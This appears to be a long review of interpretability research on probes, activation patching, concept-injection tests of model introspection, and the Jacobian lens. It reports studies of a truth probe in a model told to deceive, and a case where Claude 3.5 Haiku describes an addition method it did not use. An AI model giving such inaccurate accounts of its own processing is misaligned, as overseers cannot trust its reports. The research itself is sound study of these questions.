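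A related objection applies to studies that match a network to a simple algorithm. Researchers learn a mapping from activations to the algorithm's variables, change a variable through the mapping, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that even a random network can pass this test if the mapping is complex enough. Because different texts produce different activations, a flexible mapping can distinguish the cases and set the activations to values that give the required output. The mapping then implements the algorithm itself, so the network doesn't have to.

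The usual reply is to allow only linear mappings, as ordinary patching along a direction does. This helps, but Tanyel and Ayvaz quote Sutter and colleagues, who observed that even a linear mapping sometimes predicts the correct output more often than the network itself, so it "may also 'learn the task'". Researchers can also run the same procedure on an untrained network, where it should fail, and test the mapping on many new inputs. Barez and colleagues suggest that some false matches pass only because the test sets are too small.

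### A hard-to-decode signal that drives the output

A model can also depend on activations from which a probe recovers little. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studies a transformer that counts black shapes in an image. The model divides the image into squares and treats each as a token. An additional token, CLS, collects information from the others, and the model computes its answer from CLS.

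In one experiment, researchers took an image with two shapes and made a copy with one of them missing. They ran the model on both images and copied the activation of the shared shape from the first run into the second. In the middle layers, this patch changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though the second image still contained only one shape. The reverse patch changed the answer from 2 to 1. Yet linear probes on the shapes' tokens in those layers recovered the count poorly. In the last layers, these probes were over 90% accurate, but patching the tokens no longer affected the answer. Probes on the CLS token also reached about 90% accuracy in the middle layers, although patching that token changed the answer only in layers near the end.

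One explanation is that the middle-layer tokens hold partial information, which later layers combine into a count. When the original image had three shapes and only the rectangle remained in the copy, patching the rectangle's activation raised the answer to 2, never to 3. Huang and Chang studied one small model and 20 pairs of images. Their patches copied entire activations, so they could not tell which property changed the answer. A non-linear probe might have found the count. Still, someone who chose where to intervene by probe accuracy alone would have missed the middle-layer tokens that affected the answer.

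### Representation and belief

The philosopher Harding holds that an activation represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, the model uses that information for its task, and the activation can misrepresent the feature. For example, if the activation for the false sentence "Quito is in Peru" had the value for "true" and the model acted on it, the model would be misrepresenting the sentence.

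The truth probe in Gemma meets the first condition because it separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Removing the probe's direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the model uses something along that direction. Removal doesn't test the third condition, because it takes a value away without putting a wrong one in its place. That test would patch the value from a true statement into a false one and check whether the model treats the false statement as true. Tiwari and colleagues did not report doing this.

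It is also unclear whether the features that affect the model's answers represent truth. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the 16 shared features, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Some of this imbalance arose because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, but "True" answers were also more likely to change (12% against 4%). The model had been told to deceive, and if it did so by working out the truth and then reversing it, weakening a signal that a statement is true should make it say "True" more often. Features that push the model towards the word "True" therefore explain the result at least as well as features that represent truth. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking for answers with other labels, such as "A" and "B", and swapping which one means "true".

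Herrmann and Levinstein set a higher standard for belief. They say the model should also act on the readings, a condition they call use. They call the conditions mentioned earlier accuracy, coherence (between a statement and its negation, for example) and uniformity across subjects.

The probe does well on accuracy. The evidence for its coherence comes from negated statements and does not cover rephrased sentences or combinations with "and" and "or". On uniformity, removing the shared features flipped some answers in ten of the twelve groups of statements, from 1% for negated facts to 24% for translations. It had no effect on plain statements about animals or negated statements about inventors. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the model may have been too sure of those answers for a small removal to change them. On use, they tested only the model's True/False answers. If the direction represented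 the model's beliefs, changing it should also affect what the model infers from a statement and the advice it gives based on that statement.

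## How to test whether a model can report its internal state

Evidence that a model uses a feature doesn't show that the model can report it. When asked about its internal state, a model can give a plausible account by drawing on its training text, which includes many descriptions of people's thoughts and explanations of how language models work. To check such an account, researchers need to know the internal state and change it while keeping the input text the same.

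### Four criteria for a genuine report

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic requires a model's description of its internal state to meet four criteria.

| Criterion | Requirement | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct. | A model claims to know something that it does not know. |
| Grounding | If the state were different, the description would change with it. | A model calls itself a transformer because its training taught it to. |
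| Internality | The state affects the description inside the model, not through text the model has already written. | A model works out that a user has got past its safety training by rereading its own strange replies. |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state before putting it into words. | Stimulation makes a model produce the word "love", so it answers that it is thinking about love. |

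This kind of accuracy concerns the model's own statement, so it differs from extraction accuracy, which can be 100% for a feature the model never mentions. A statement can also be right for reasons unrelated to the state it describes, as the case of Ecuador's currency showed.

The fourth criterion is the hardest to test, and Lindsey does not claim to have shown directly that any model meets it. The indirect approach is to ask a question that the stimulated word doesn't answer. When asked whether it notices an unexpected thought, the model has to begin its reply with "yes" or "no", and stimulating "love" should favour neither. A correct "yes" then suggests that something in the model registered the stimulation. This argument fails if the stimulation also makes "yes" more likely for every question.

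### Concept injection

Lindsey's main test is concept injection, which applies steering to questions about the model itself. For the concept "bread", it works like this:

1. Run the model on "Tell me about bread." and save the activation at the last token before the reply. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. This gives the concept vector, *v* = *h*(bread) − average *h*(other words).
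2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half of the trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. From just before the question until the end of the reply, add the vector at one layer, at a chosen strength.
5. Run control trials with the same text and no added vector.

The prompt is identical in both kinds of trial, so any systematic difference in the model's answers must come from the changed activations. To exclude reports that the model could have based on its own output, Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and then changed its answer. It could have inferred the injection from that misplaced word.

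Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, separate four scores:

- detection rate = share of injection trials in which the model reports an injection
- false-alarm rate = share of control trials in which it reports one
- introspection rate = share of injection trials in which it reports an injection and names the right concept
- forced identification rate = share of injection trials in which it names the right concept after the researchers have started its reply with a "yes"

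The results for Gemma-3-27B show why a test must measure false alarms as well as detections. Before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the model reported an injection in about 40% of injection trials and 42.3% of control trials, so it could not tell them apart. The finished assistant had a similar detection rate, 39.5% in one set of 100 concepts, with no false alarms.

On those same concepts, the assistant's forced identification rate was 57.7%. It could often name an injected concept even when it would not have reported the injection. But adding a "bread" vector late in the network makes the word "bread" more likely, so a correct name is weak evidence of introspection by itself.

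### Results for Claude and for open models

Lindsey tested nine Claude models with vectors for 50 randomly chosen words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both released in 2025, did best. At the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, they detected and named the concept in roughly 20% of trials. The standard versions of the models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials.

The 20% is approximate. Lindsey chose the layer and strength based on their results on this test, which tends to raise the score. If each word counted as one observation, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way.

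The model failed in several ways. With weak injections, it usually detected nothing. With strong ones, it often wrote about the concept as if it were real, for example describing a speck of dust after an injection of "dust". In one trial where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The vector had clearly affected the reply, even though the model did not report the injection.

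The model might claim to detect a thought just to get a chance to mention the concept, so Lindsey told it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials. It did much worse when Lindsey didn't explain the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it was aware of the injected concept.

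Researchers outside Anthropic cannot inject vectors into Claude, so they use open models. In November 2026, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, reported tests of six models that accept images as well as text. Each model saw a plain grey image and had to say what it saw, whether someone had injected a thought, and what the thought was. As a baseline, the researchers made the same injection but asked for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts. These are the results for four of the models:

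| Model | Detects the injection | Detects and names the exact concept | Names it in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.7% | 21.3% |

Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest detection rate but hardly ever named the injected concept. Only Gemma 3 named the concept more often when asked about injected thoughts than in the baseline. Both Qwen3.5 models are newer than Gemma 3 but did not show this increase. The ability varies so much between models that the 2025 results for Claude don't show how well Anthropic's current models would do.

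Gemma's success also depended on the image. With a more lenient rule for matching words, it detected and named 34.7% of the concepts when the image was plain grey, but only 2.7% when the image showed an unrelated object.

### What zero false alarms can show

A model that gives no false alarms in a small number of control trials may still have a substantial false-alarm rate. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

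*p*_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's test on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with few control trials for each. The table gives the upper limits for these results and others. The last row uses the corresponding formula for three false alarms.

| Study and model | False alarms | Upper limit of the true rate |
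|---|---|---|
| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen | 0 of 30 | 9.5% |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama | 0 of 50 | 5.8% |
| Lindsey, Claude | 0 of 100 | 3.0% |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, Gemma | 3 of 972 | 0.8% |

Such a limit matters when the detection rate is low. When Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts at layer 30, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of trials, far more than false alarms could explain. At layer 80, it reported one in only 3.6% of trials, and thirty control trials are too few to rule out that all of those reports were false alarms.

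A false-alarm rate also applies only to the prompt used to measure it. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues reworded their prompt, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of ordinary pictures, although they had injected nothing. As the injected thought, it named an association with the picture, such as "loyalty" for a dog.

### Controls for a bias towards "yes"

Injecting a concept might make a model say "yes" to everything, and ordinary control trials cannot detect this. To check, researchers inject a concept and ask an unrelated question whose answer is plainly "no". Lindsey did this with Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers.

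Small models can fail this test completely. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) measured how much injections raised Llama-3.1-8B's preference for "Yes" over "No", using 40 combinations of layer and strength. It compared the increase for a question about injected thoughts with the increase for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two increases were almost identical in every combination, with a correlation of 0.999, so the apparent detection in this model was just a general bias towards "Yes".

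Qwen3-235B showed little bias on simple factual questions, but Lederman and Mahowald also tried false claims closer to the original question, asking Qwen whether *another* model had received an injection. At many layers, it answered "yes" as often as when they asked about Qwen itself, so its detection rate at those layers is poor evidence of introspection.

Even at the layers that passed this test, Qwen agreed with some absurd claims. With a strong injection at layer 30, it agreed in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. In 16.3% of coherent replies, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At these layers, Qwen still said "yes" more often to the real question than to any of the false ones. A tendency to agree with strange claims about injections probably explains part of its detection rate, but doesn't seem to explain all of it.

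Macar and colleagues tested a more specific version of the bias explanation in Gemma-3-27B and found that a single "yes" direction cannot fully explain the model's detections. If the model detected a concept only because the concept's vector pointed partly in that direction, adding a vector and adding its exact opposite could not both lead to detection. They took 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, and injected the difference between the two vectors and then the reverse. The model detected both injections in 23.3% of these pairs, compared with 3.2% of pairs of concepts it usually missed.

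### Noticing an injection without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model registers that something unusual has happened but can't identify the concept from that signal. They tested 821 concepts at layers throughout both models. The table gives the lowest and highest rates by layer, counting only coherent replies.

| Model | Detection | Correct identification | Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" |
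|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 21.3% |

Qwen's best identification rate came from injections at layer 70, which made many of its replies incoherent, so the rate may be based on an unusual subset of trials.

Qwen guessed "apple" in 3,542 of its 4,733 wrong identifications. It also gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word, so "apple" looks like its default answer when it has to name something. If detection had given Qwen some idea of the concept, its mistakes should often have been close to the right answer, such as "ice" for "snow".

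Wrong guesses cannot show where the right ones come from, so Lederman and Mahowald looked for ways to change detection and identification separately. In one experiment, they edited the conversation so that the model's earlier reply was "Bread." instead of "Ok." when the injected concept was bread. In Qwen, this raised identification by up to 17.7 points and detection by up to 11.4. In another experiment, wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's reply and right ones after 15 to 43, depending on the layer. This fits their explanation that the injected vector gradually pushes the model from its default guess to the right word.

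They also stopped adding the vector when the prompt ended, so it no longer acted on the reply. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at layers 50 to 90. This supports their view less than it first appears to, because there was no significant drop at layers 20 to 40, which include the layers where the control questions had made detection most credible.

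In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence against the content-agnostic view. They added a concept vector while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed a fixed opening exchange, then removed it before asking whether a concept had been injected. The vector could therefore affect the answer only through what the model had stored about the earlier tokens. With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also explained how a model might access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probability rose from 0.8% to 39.9%.

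They then asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected. It had to answer with a number from a list in shuffled order, so a push towards the word "death" would not favour any particular number. They measured the mutual information between the injected concept and the chosen one, which can be at most log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits. With that prompt, the model's preferred number was right 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". They took these figures from a layer near the end of the network because the signal faded before the output.

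A detector with no information about content could not produce these choices. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the experiment shows only that an injection's effects persist, not that the model recognises them as effects of an injection. If "death" is still unusually active in the stored activations, the model may favour it from the list without representing anything about its own state. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. They also report that identification was best with a prompt under which detection was no better than chance. Across the 24 prompts, detection and identification tended to improve together in this model, but not in two larger ones.

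The Gemma results are evidence against one part of the content-agnostic account. Lederman and Mahowald attribute correct names to ordinary steering, but with the same steering, Gemma named the concept in only 3.3% of trials when the question did not mention injected thoughts, compared with 31.3% when it did. Gemma may differ from Qwen, or mentioning injected thoughts may make the model more likely to say a word whose probability steering has already raised.

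### Reporting where an injection happened

Asking where an injection happened avoids a bias towards "yes", because that bias does not favour one place over another. Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of several sentences and asked the model which one. Llama-3.1-8B, which had failed their yes-or-no test, picked the right sentence out of five about 88% of the time at its best layer and strength. The ability is real but weak at most settings. In a version with ten sentences, the model's accuracy averaged 16.8% over all the layers and strengths they tried, where chance is 10%.

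*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) examines how models report their internal states. In its test, a prompt lists ten words with labels, such as the digits 0 to 9. The researchers either add a concept vector at one of the words or leave all of them unchanged. The model must answer with that word's label, or "none" if no vector was added. Only the first token of the answer counts, so the model has no earlier output from which to infer the added vector, and the researchers don't need a judge to score the answer.

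They repeated the test with digits, letters and number words as labels, each in normal and shuffled order. The table shows the averages over these six versions, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% (44.5–65.3%) | 89.4% (73.3–96.7%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% (27.2–71.6%) | 62.8% (13.3–96.7%) |
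| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% (39.0–84.2%) | 87.8% (50.0–100%) |

All three models did far better than the 10% expected from guessing a position. But Zou and colleagues had searched each model's vocabulary for concepts that worked well, and kept the best 300. They tested the models on 100 of these, with new lists of words. The results therefore apply to new contexts, but ordinary concepts would score lower. Llama also gave many false alarms in some versions of the test. With shuffled digits, it named a position in 87% of trials without an injection.

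The injections were also extreme. They were made at or near the first layer, and the added vector was three to six times as long as the original activation. A model that can locate these injections may not be able to locate the smaller changes that occur in normal use.

To find the parts of the model responsible, the researchers swapped the outputs of attention heads between runs with and without an injection. They found that sets of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affect whether the model reports a position at all, while one or two "router heads" in a later layer help determine which position it reports.

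One experiment took the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3–5%. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run without an injection, the models usually answered "none", even if the router heads carried information about a position. The models' reports therefore depend on identifiable internal steps, which is good evidence that the reports are grounded and internal.

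### The anomaly-detection objection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could pass these tests by detecting that something is unusual, without representing that its own activations have changed. In Lindsey's experiment, "my activations were changed" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so correct answers cannot show which of the two the model detects.

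To separate them, they added trials in which they left the activations alone and instead manipulated the text, by stating in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. When the only options were an injected thought or no injection, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B passed the usual test, with some correct detections and very few false alarms. But both models also classified many of the text manipulations as injections. The researchers then added text manipulation as a third option. Llama performed near chance and chose injection too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

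Singh and colleagues add that even a perfect score would not be conclusive. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain length could give reports that are accurate, grounded and internal, but it would only be applying a threshold to a number. They think that showing a model does more than this would take evidence about how it produces its reports, as well as tests that such a model would answer differently from one that only applies a threshold.

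Zou and colleagues reply that anomaly detection can be the first stage of introspection under Lindsey's criteria, provided that the model does not translate the internal change directly into an answer. They argue that the gate heads show a stage in between, because information about the position is not enough to produce a report. Such a stage does go beyond a direct link from injection to answer, but a gate alone does not show that the model represents its own state, since a thermostat with an off switch also has a stage that can block its output.

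They also argue that their models are not detecting just any anomaly. When they replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length, the models chose the right position in 0.84%, 6.71% and 0% of trials, and reported positions about as often as without an injection. This rules out a simple detector of large changes. But the comparison is uneven, because they had selected the concepts, but not the random vectors, for success. A detector of meaningful but out-of-place content would also not respond to random vectors.

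In another control, Zou and colleagues changed a word in the list to the concept word, without an injection. The models rarely reported its position. But the list already consisted of unrelated words, so another one was hardly unusual. Zou and colleagues did not test whether their models could distinguish an injection from an unusual change to the text.

A model may be capable of introspection even if it fails to identify the source of a change, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. It might represent the content of its internal state correctly but be wrong about the cause. In simpler cases, some models can also distinguish an injected concept from the text they are given. Lindsey injected a concept while Claude models read an unrelated sentence. The models could report the concept when asked about their thoughts and repeat the sentence when asked about the text, both well above chance. Gemma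 was less reliable in the image experiment. In 22.7% of trials, it reported the injected concept as something visible, and this rose to 51% when Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues doubled the injection strength.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is harder to explain by supposing that the model answers "yes" whenever something is unusual. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. Claude normally called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the "bread" vector into the activations from before that reply, Claude tended to accept the word as intentional. If Claude were only detecting tampering, it should have objected more after the injection, because Lindsey had now altered both the text and the activations. The result suggests that Claude judges whether it meant to write a word by comparing the word with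 its earlier internal state. This may be a narrow check for a match, which would not require a general ability to examine its own state.

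## Why a model may be unable to report a feature it holds and uses

A language model can add two numbers correctly and then describe a method that it did not use. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add numbers such as 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at the same time. One estimates the size of the answer, at around 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer must end in 5. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, it described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens.

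The researchers found evidence for the two paths in the model's internals. They used transcoders, which are networks that imitate an MLP step with a few active features at a time, and traced how these features influenced one another. They also recorded the activity of arithmetic features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One feature was active when the sum ended in 95. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) later examined this feature with a new method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They found that it responds to numbers ending in 5 and to numbers whose last two digits are close to 95, and that it favours answers ending in 95. The feature therefore combines the two paths.

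The only evidence for the wrong description is the model's reply, which misstates what the model did but does not show that the model searched its own processing and found nothing. The model may have taken the question as a request to justify the answer, and its training text contains many explanations of addition by carrying the one.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find out which part of an activation a model can put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change in an activation affects what the model says, either immediately or later in the text:

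1. Run the model on a text and take the activation at one layer and token.
2. For each number in the activation, compute how much a tiny increase would change each number in the final layer, at that token and at every later one. These rates form a table called the Jacobian.
3. Do this for many tokens in 1,000 texts and average the tables.
4. Multiply the average table by the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

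In symbols, the average table for layer ℓ is

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*

over all texts, all tokens *t* and all tokens *t*′ from *t* onwards. With *W*_U as the model's own scoring matrix, the reading of an activation *h* is

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*_U norm(*J*_ℓ *h*))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. Each row of *W*_U *J*_ℓ is a direction for one token, called its J-lens vector. If an activation points strongly along the vector for "dollar", then in an average text it would make the model more likely to say "dollar" at some point.

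The averaging removes effects that depend on the particular text. Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the researchers average over two texts. Raising the first number by 1 raises the score for "dollar" by 2 in one text and by 4 in the other. Raising the second number by 1 raises the score by 3 in one text and lowers it by 3 in the other. The J-lens vector for "dollar" is then (3, 0). Its second entry is 0 because the second number's effects cancel, even though that number affects the score in both texts.

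A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so one could build almost any activation from enough J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts. The best approximation under these limits is the reportable part of the activation, which they call its J-space component, and the rest is the remainder. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they mainly studied, the reportable part never explained more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions would. It had meaningful content only in the middle layers, from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the network. After that, the lens mostly shows the next word.

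### Splitting a concept vector in two

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. In one example, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer, and the model answered "Soccer". When they removed the activation's reading along the "Soccer" vector and added an equal amount of the "Rugby" vector, the model answered "Rugby".

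But a direction that the lens does not pick out might have changed the answer just as well. To test this, the researchers made concept vectors without the lens, the way Lindsey did for concept injection. They then approximated each concept vector with 16 J-lens vectors and treated this approximation as the reportable part. The reportable part contained a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance.

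They scaled both parts to the same length and repeated the swap with each. They counted a swap as successful if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers, even if the model did not name it. Swapping the reportable part succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

Scaling the parts to the same length favours the reportable part, because the remainder is almost four times as long in a typical concept vector. An injection experiment shows that this does not explain the difference. Gurnee and colleagues added each part to the activations of the user's message and asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought. The model named the right concept almost as often with the reportable part as with pure J-lens vectors. It rarely did so with the remainder, even at strengths several times greater.

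The remainder's small effect could still pass through the reportable part. A later layer might detect "rugby" in the remainder and write it into the reportable part. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by clamping the relevant J-lens readings, which means holding them at their values from an undisturbed run, at every token and layer. With the clamp, the remainder had no effect in the naming experiment and almost none in the injection experiment.

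This control has a weakness in the last layers, where the J-lens vector for "rugby" is nearly the same as the direction that makes the model produce the word. Clamping the vector there would keep the model from saying "rugby" no matter which route the information had taken.

Another experiment avoids this problem because the clamped concept is not the answer. It used 90 questions that require an unspoken intermediate step, such as working out that a description refers to China before answering a question about China. The researchers built a probe direction for each intermediate concept by averaging activations on prompts that implied it in different ways. They split this direction as before, now with 25 J-lens vectors, and the reportable part made up roughly 10–15% of its variance. Then they swapped in another concept, such as France, and checked whether the model's top answer changed to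 the one that fits France.

| What they swapped | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Reportable part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the clamp | 0% | 6% |

The remainder affected reasoning more than naming, but most of that effect also passed through the reportable part.

### Features that guide the text without being named

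Much of what the model needs for ordinary text prediction seems to stay in the remainder. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the same passage after two different questions. When they asked for the next word, the model chose one that fitted the passage's past tense, but "past" never appeared among the lens's top ten words. When they asked when the events took place, "past" did appear while the model was reading the passage.

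The result was similar for parts of speech. When asked for the next word, the model answered with the adjective "unacceptable", and no word for "adjective" appeared in the lens. When asked which part of speech would come next, it answered correctly, and words for "adjective" appeared in the lens at three tokens of the passage. Dialect, formality, grammatical number and tone showed the same pattern. In every case the model's next word fitted the property, so the model must have used some information about that property. But this is an inference from the output, since the researchers did not change the property inside the model.

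To continue a text whose lines all break at about the same width, a model has to track the number of characters in a line. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 did this well while the J-lens showed almost no numbers. When asked how long a line was, the model answered "46" in one example, and the J-lens showed numbers at twenty tokens. Swapping the J-lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65", but the same swap did not move the line breaks when the model was continuing the text. The model evidently had a count that guided its line breaks, but not in the form it used for reports.

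The model could name the tense and the line length once asked, so its inability to report them was not permanent. The question caused it to represent the information in another form. Gurnee and colleagues do not know how this happens.

A word can also appear in the lens when the task does not depend on it. While Sonnet 4.5 read Spanish passages, "Spanish" appeared at similar rates whatever the task. When "Spanish" was swapped for "French", the model said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked.

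An experiment with a longer calculation may explain why a model gave a wrong account of how it added 36 + 59. On the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. Swapping 21 or 42 for another number makes the model use the new number in the remaining steps. But swapping 4 or 17 has almost no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition outside the part it can report and put only the result there. If it handles 36 + 59 the same way, it can report 95 but not how it got there, and has to fill in a method from general knowledge of arithmetic. Gurnee and colleagues did not test this by asking the model to explain these sums.

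### Reading a feature from the remainder

A probe can still detect a feature after researchers remove the reportable part of the probe's direction. Gurnee and colleagues built probes for four properties: a piece of code's programming language, a sentence's tense, a word's part of speech and whether a word is in capitals. Each probe's direction was the average activation on texts with the property minus the average on texts without it. They then used 25 J-lens vectors to remove the reportable part of each direction, and tested the probe on 24 texts per property.

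Texts that really had the property raised the probe's reading by three to six standard deviations. Past-tense sentences raised the tense probe's reading by six, even though the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. Gurnee and colleagues report these differences but not how accurately the probes classify texts. If the readings with and without the property formed two bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between them would classify about 93% of cases correctly when the curves were three standard deviations apart and 99.9% when they were six apart.

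The reverse also occurred when the model was told to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python. In the lens, "python" rose by several standard deviations, but the probe for Python code stayed within about one standard deviation of its normal reading. The model had put the word into the reportable part without representing the code itself as Python.

The tense result is the most direct evidence that a feature can be easy to extract while its name is absent from what the model is ready to report. The researchers did not ask for the tense in that condition, and the model could name it when they asked elsewhere, so the result is not a failed self-report. Removing 25 J-lens vectors may also leave some reportable information behind. And past-tense sentences contain past-tense verbs, so the probe may partly be detecting word forms, which a text-only baseline would reveal. Even so, anyone who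 probes a whole activation is working mostly with information outside the reportable part, so a model's failure to mention a feature that a probe finds is weak evidence against the probe.

The model's weights may explain why it has trouble reporting the remainder. In the middle layers, MLP steps amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and some attention heads specialise in copying these vectors from one token to another. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of middle-layer heads that copied them best, the rate at which the model reported injected concepts fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of random heads did not lower it. Yet switching off the copying heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5% of tokens, compared with 2% for random heads. A feature that these heads do not copy could therefore affect the text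 around it without reaching the tokens where the model writes its report.

### Is the result circular?

The lens selects directions for their effect on words, so we would expect those directions to affect which word the model says, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic published three invited commentaries by outside researchers as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one, Patrick Butlin and co-authors from Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies possible consciousness in AI, point out that we should expect the lens to find directions with large internal effects. The directions' wide influence could result from how Gurnee and colleagues selected them, even if the directions had little else in common.

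The best reply comes from the experiments on reasoning, in which researchers change a concept that the model never says. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model needs the intermediate concept "spider". Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. The "spider" vector might contain some of the direction for "8", so Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8". In the 90 two-step questions, they had found the concepts' directions without the lens.

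The naming result is still partly circular, because the vector was divided according to its effect on words, and that explains part of the gap between 59% and 5%. But dividing it this way does not guarantee that the reportable part will be so small, or that the remainder will have so little effect on reports even at several times the strength.

Butlin and colleagues also distinguish a set of representations that the model can report and reason with from a single unified system that controls them all. They find strong evidence that the set exists but are not yet convinced that the system does. The existence of the set is enough to explain why a model can report some features and not others.

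### Concepts longer than one token

Each J-lens vector belongs to one token, so the lens has no single vector for "blackmail" or "photosynthesis" and shows only fragments such as "black" and "phot". Barez and colleagues also list this as a limitation of the method. The remainder may contain concepts that the model could report but the lens cannot identify, so the 6–7% is an estimate for one method and may be too low.

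When an experiment swapped one concept for another across different questions, the swap succeeded in 42 of 48 cases for countries but in none of 48 for number words. Gurnee and colleagues cannot tell whether the number swaps failed because the model processes small numbers outside the reportable part or because it represents them within that part along directions that differ from the J-lens vectors.

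A template lens was meant to remove the restriction to single-token words. Claude wrote passages that each of about 12,700 common words would naturally complete. To get a vector for each word, the method averages the studied model's activations at the end of that word's passages and compares the average with those for other words. Swapping the Tchaikovsky vector with the Beethoven vector changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". The method worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. However, it is based on what usually comes next, not on the measured effects of changing an activation, and it sometimes shows the final answer before the intermediate steps.

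### The comparison with human consciousness

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory behind the word "workspace" in the paper's title. According to this theory, most processing in the brain is unconscious, and a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that many specialised processes can use. In their commentary, they call the J-space a landmark because it lets researchers test a workspace mechanism directly. They compare the addition case to experiments in which people misdescribe the reasons for their own choices, but say the evidence for such a gap in the J-space is still thin.

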